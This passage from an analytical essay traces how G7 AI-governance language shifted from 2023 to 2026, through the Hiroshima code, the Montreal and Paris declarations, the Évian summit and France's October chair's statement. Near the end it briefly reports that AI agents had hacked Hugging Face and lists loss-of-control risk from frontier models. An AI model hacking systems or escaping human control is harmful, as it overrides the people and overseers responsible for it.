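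### Whether the code can connect different laws

Schildkraut and Millar took the clause about "unique approaches" as proof that the G7 agreed on general principles but had no consensus on how to regulate advanced AI. They use "interoperability" to mean that a company which complies with one country's rules has complied with every country's. The code does not achieve this, because an American developer still has to meet the AI Act's requirements or keep its product out of Europe. They expected AI regulation to develop as privacy law has, with conflicting statutes leading some companies to spend heavily on compliance and others to avoid certain markets. They thought international technical standards were more likely to bring the regulatory systems together.

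The conclusion about compliance is sound, but "illusion" is too strong a word for the code itself. The G7 members acknowledged in the text that they would implement it differently. They agreed on much of what a careful developer should do, such as testing models, reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft, but not on whether to make companies do it.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with each G7 member's rules and guidance and found considerable overlap. They argue that, because of this overlap, the code could serve as a common reference even without new legislation. Businesses could refer to it in contracts, and a court might consider it when deciding whether a developer was liable for harm. Governments could copy its provisions into their own rules, as Japan did in its business guidelines. A developer would then face similar expectations in several countries,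 even if the penalties differed.

CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) proposed reflecting the G7 code in Canada's AI bill, a Japanese proposal for a law on foundation models, and the work that followed Biden's executive order on AI. The bill has since died, Japan has dropped the proposal and Trump has cancelled the order. That left the paper's suggestion that the G7 code could inform the EU's code of practice, which turns the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models into specific measures. The EU published its code in July 2025. Interface noted that, unlike the Hiroshima process, the EU's code is connected to a law that regulators can enforce.

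Habuka and Socol de la Osa also concede that the G7 code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They recommend a glossary, a framework for sorting systems by risk, and standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing incident information. On this point they are close to their critics, since a developer cannot show that it has complied with an ambiguous provision. They are more optimistic mainly because they expect governments to fill in the detail together, whereas Schildkraut and Millar saw little willingness to compromise.

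No regulator appears to have announced that it accepts a G7 report as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. Such acceptance would be a practical test of the optimistic view. The AI Act leaves some room for it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by means other than the EU's code, so a developer could send the Commission the test results behind its G7 report. The report alone would be weak evidence because nobody has verified it, and even adherence to the EU's own code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026) presents the reporting framework and the EU's instruments as complementary, a more modest claim than that one can replace the other.

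In Japan, a G7 report could provide much of the evidence that a developer follows the business guidelines, but the developer has no legal duty to prove that it does.

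## The ministers' texts after the change in US policy, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House argued that Biden's requirements had burdened companies unnecessarily and threatened the country's technological lead.

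The administration set out its programme in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. The plan listed the G7 and the OECD among the international bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI, and objected that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome rules or vague "codes of conduct". The United States had helped to write the Hiroshima code less than two years earlier. The plan still provided for federal experts to test the most capable models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

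In 2026 the administration moved partway back towards supervising AI developers, though by agreement with them. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The G7's reporting framework does not require outside audits. But the US arrangement is between the government and the companies, and other governments have no role in the checking.

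### Montreal, December 2025

In Montreal on 9 December 2025, the digital ministers adopted their first declaration since the change in US policy. They titled the AI section "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" and devoted most of it to helping small firms and public offices use AI.

The ministers still used the term "risk-based" at Montreal, but less prominently. At Takasaki they had asked for risk-based policies and regulations. The G7 (2025) ministers recognised a need to increase trust in AI, "such as through sector-specific and risk-based approaches". This wording makes risk-based approaches only an example of how to build trust, and does not specify whether governments or companies should adopt them. "Sector-specific" describes British and American practice better than the AI Act, which covers every sector in a single law.

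The ministers no longer mentioned interoperability between governance frameworks. They used "interoperable" once, to describe privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing it.

The ministers said they had "built on" the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process with a toolkit for small firms. They recognised the role of its reporting framework in giving users confidence through "voluntary actions by AI providers", and encouraged the OECD to write guidance to help people understand the published reports.

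### Paris, May 2026

In the declaration that the G7 (2026) ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May, neither "risk-based" nor "interoperability" appears.

| Term | Montreal, December 2025 | Paris, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk-based" | Once, as a way to increase trust in AI | Absent |
| "Interoperability" or "interoperable" | Once, about privacy technologies | Absent |
| "Pro-innovation" | Absent | Once, about addressing the risks of AI |
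| "Adoption", in the sections on AI | 9 times | 18 times |
| "Comparability" | Absent | Once, about frameworks for assessing risk |

The count for "adoption" exaggerates the change, because the Paris sections on AI are much longer and several of the mentions are in project titles. The other differences are small in number but concern the terms the 2023 compromise rested on.

The Paris ministers named risks from design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and misuse by people who want to launch cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They proposed to deal with these through "a pro-innovation approach". That term is even vaguer than "risk-based" about what a government should do, since almost any policy short of a ban could count as pro-innovation.

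"Comparability" partly replaced "interoperability" as the ministers' goal, and it was less ambitious. If two countries' frameworks were interoperable in the sense that Habuka described before Takasaki, an assessment made in one could count in the other. Comparable frameworks only let officials see where the two assessments differ, and a company may still have to do both. The ministers promised only to start discussions "with a view to improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". They had already kept a reference to comparable assessment in the Takasaki text after giving up on common standards.

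The ministers also hoped that the reporting framework would "advance coherence" in how risks are assessed and reported. In 2023, negotiators had removed the aim of coherent governance from a draft, according to the Yomiuri. The word was presumably easier to accept in 2026 because it applied to assessment and reporting methods rather than to national law.

### "Acknowledge", "note", "commend"

In diplomatic texts, governments use "acknowledge" and "note" to recognise that something exists, and "welcome" or "commend" to approve of it. In Paris, the ministers acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process, noted that G7 engagements had strengthened their commitment to trustworthy AI, and commended the revised reporting framework. Taken alone, these verbs make the ministers seem less supportive of the process than of its reporting framework.

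The verbs are weak evidence, however. In the same declaration the ministers "acknowledge" the work of the G7's own cybersecurity group and "note" several papers by the French presidency, and France is very unlikely to have meant that as a slight to its own work. It is more telling that they never mention the code of conduct. In Montreal they still called the questionnaire the "Code of Conduct Reporting Framework", but in Paris they called it the "Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework". The new name would suit a government that had complained about vague codes of conduct, but it is also the OECD's usual name for the scheme.

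In the Japanese press, 春夏冬 wrote that the ministers had recognised the Hiroshima AI Process as an important platform, but in the English text they describe only the reporting framework that way.

The ministers also dropped the adjective "safe" from their description of AI. The aim of the Hiroshima code was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", whereas the Montreal and Paris declarations both refer to "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". In Paris the ministers wrote about safety in connection with children online. The British government's web page for the G7 (2026) declaration nevertheless lists "AI safety" first among its subjects. The Trump administration was not alone in preferring to speak of security, since the UK and the US had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes in 2025.

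### Stray brackets in the energy passage

The published Paris declaration contains two unmatched closing square brackets. The G7 ministers expect innovation to improve the "reliability and resilience] of energy systems" and recommend investing in "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable] energy systems". Both brackets appear in the copy on the Japanese communications ministry's website and in the University of Toronto's copy, which credits the French economy ministry, so neither website introduced them.

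Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not yet agreed. These two closing brackets probably survived from a draft, but without the opening brackets nobody can tell how many words were in question. The British government describes the text as agreed. Brackets can also mark something trivial, as in Japan's copy of the G7's Montreal declaration (2025), which has line numbers and puts brackets around "the Republic of Korea", a guest, probably because the guest list awaited confirmation. Canada's final version has the same words without brackets.

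"Durable" is an odd adjective for an energy supply in English, but in French it means "sustainable". The ministers also discussed AI's energy needs without mentioning climate or emissions. "Durable" may have been a compromise with Washington or a poor translation. Either way, the brackets concern energy and are not evidence of a dispute over AI rules.

### Explanations for the new vocabulary

American pressure is the obvious explanation for the change in wording, though the timing does not fit neatly. The administration had said it wanted less regulation and had criticised the G7's work by name, and under the consensus rule it could have any sentence removed. Yet the ministers still used "risk-based" in Montreal, almost eleven months after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and dropped it only in Paris. "Pro-innovation" was also a British slogan before the G7 adopted it, and appeared in the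 title of the UK's 2023 white paper.

The G7 presidencies had their own priorities. Canada made business use of AI a theme of its year, and the ministers in Montreal were carrying out the statement on "AI for Prosperity" that the leaders had agreed at Kananaskis in June 2025. According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, only eight of the nearly 50 commitments in the leaders' statement recognised any risk, a deliberate departure from the G7's 2018 Charlevoix statement, which had emphasised risks. Canada was host and Trump was US president both times, so a change of host or president does not explain the difference, but both governments' policies had changed in between.

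Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticised the outcome of the Kananaskis summit and proposed joint research on evaluating models, coordinated disclosure by companies and shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. It argued that no country would lose its competitive advantage by taking these steps.

French priorities explain less of the 2026 text. A contributor to *G7 France*, a collection of essays on the 2026 summit, expected France to concentrate on AI safety and "strong international governance". France put secure AI first on the Paris agenda, and its interest in open models, which suit companies such as Mistral, accounts for a long passage on "AI openness". But if France wanted strong governance, it had no evident reason to remove "risk-based", a term the EU uses for its own law.

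European policy had also changed. In November 2025, three weeks before the Montreal meeting, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the EU postponed them the following July. Another essay in *G7 France* lists the funding and schemes that accompanied this change: the EU's InvestAI initiative, intended to mobilise €200 billion; a German "living lab" for small and medium-sized firms adopting AI; and a €24 million French guarantee fund for firms of the same size. European ministers therefore had domestic reasons to sign a text about adoption.

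The three explanations probably each apply to different parts of the text. The emphasis on adoption can be explained without American pressure, because every delegation wanted it. The removal of the older terms is harder to explain unless someone objected to them. Japan had proposed "interoperability" in 2023 and "risk-based" had not disadvantaged the EU, so the United States is the most likely objector. No delegation has confirmed this on the record.

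### The suspended models and the Évian summit

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors were already concerned about the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. On 19 May 2026, ten days before the Paris declaration, they agreed to exchange more information about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to a Japanese press conference summarised in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). The digital ministers' declaration does not use the word "frontier".

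Anthropic released two more powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The following Saturday, two days before the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, it announced that it was closing users' access to both. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the company said the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that foreigners be prevented from using either model.

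The US administration had cancelled a duty to report safety tests, and was now deciding who could use a finished product. The two positions are consistent if the aim is American advantage and security, but besides the harm that a model might do, the other G7 governments now had to consider that Washington could cut off their companies and banks from it at a few days' notice.

techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*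 (2026) adds that the leaders wanted regulators, banks and technology companies to share information.

European leaders at Évian discussed AI regulation together with access to AI models. President Macron called for better regulation of AI and warned against "non-cooperation between democracies", according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe and the United States both had an interest in people being able to use the best models with confidence, because they used each other's technology and their financial systems were connected.

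In a commentary for the G7 Research Group, one analyst wrote that the US government "now knows it needs some AI regulation" and that all the leaders wanted to stop China from winning the AI race. The claim about regulation is too broad if it means general duties on developers. The administration had not proposed such duties, though it had shown that it would restrict a particular model when it saw a threat to national security.

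The United States was still arguing against regulation. On 2 September it hosted innovation ministers from the G20, a larger group of major economies, in North Carolina, where they called on countries to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation by companies, Jiji Press reported in Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). Three weeks later Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was talking to foreign counterparts about a new AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

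### The chair's statement of October 2026

France convened the digital ministers again on 20 October, online, to follow up on the Paris and Évian meetings. They discussed AI security and the protection of minors, and France issued a chair's statement on AI security. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation, which 春夏冬 summarised.

The list of risks had grown since May and now included, besides cybersecurity and misuse, unintended behaviour by frontier models that could lead to a loss of control. This may be because AI agents had hacked Hugging Face in the intervening months, although the published accounts do not connect the two.

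The ministers and other representatives discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, to identify, assess and reduce its risks. The statement also records a need for G7 members to coordinate and converge in how they understand and identify risks and incidents and share information about them. "Convergent" is a stronger term than "comparable" because it implies that practices should become more alike. But it applies only to what governments know and tell each other, so the duties they place on companies can still differ as much as before, with fines in the EU and voluntary commitments in the US. Two of Tech Policy Press's suggestions from 2025, joint work on evaluation and sharing information about threats, had by then reached the ministers' agenda in some form.

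France pointed to existing bodies for the practical work: the international network of AI testing institutes, the OECD, the Hiroshima reporting framework and several standards organisations. Two of the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the European standards for the AI Act, so convergence on standards could bring other countries' practice closer to the EU's without anyone having to state this explicitly. Cooperation with developers would be voluntary.

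春夏冬 thought this arrangement favoured Japan, which can offer the Hiroshima framework as it stands, whereas a new institution would have led countries to compete over its design and leadership. At the meeting, Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered help with risk assessment and spoke of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the Hiroshima wording that the Paris declaration had altered.

The most concrete new idea was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response when a serious, fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several policy areas. Responsibility is currently spread over four groups: one for digital policy, one of national cybersecurity agencies, one of financial supervisors and one under the foreign ministries. According to 春夏冬, the members "were able to explore" such a group as one of several options but did not decide to create it. The idea resembles what Solomon had described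 in September, but no published source links the two.

### Why a chair's statement

A chair's statement commits only the country that issues it, so the October text does not establish that the United States or any other member accepted the call for convergence. The use of a chair's statement also does not prove that any member refused, because ministers may not have had time to negotiate a joint text at a short online meeting called to follow up a declaration less than five months old.

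According to 春夏冬, the French presidency, not the members together, recognised the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" because such models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), signed three weeks later, contains nearly the same sentence. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and compliance with "rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities. When the list of signatories came out on 9 November, France and Canada were the only G7 countries on it, alongside Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

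The sentence therefore looks like French wording that France could not, or did not try to, get the whole G7 to adopt. The missing signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan had not signed the declaration any more than the United States had, and it remained open to new endorsements. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic did sign.

G7 members could still agree on a joint text about AI security that autumn. Their foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued a joint declaration (G7, 2026). It warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and stressed stronger security in AI governance, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). In May, the digital ministers had already agreed on the danger of malicious use. France went further in what it published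 in its own name in October, which covered measures developers might take before release and arrangements for handling incidents. The members' laws differ most on those subjects.

France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026. If the members have not created the high-level group by then, the United States, which holds the presidency next, will decide whether the idea stays on the agenda.
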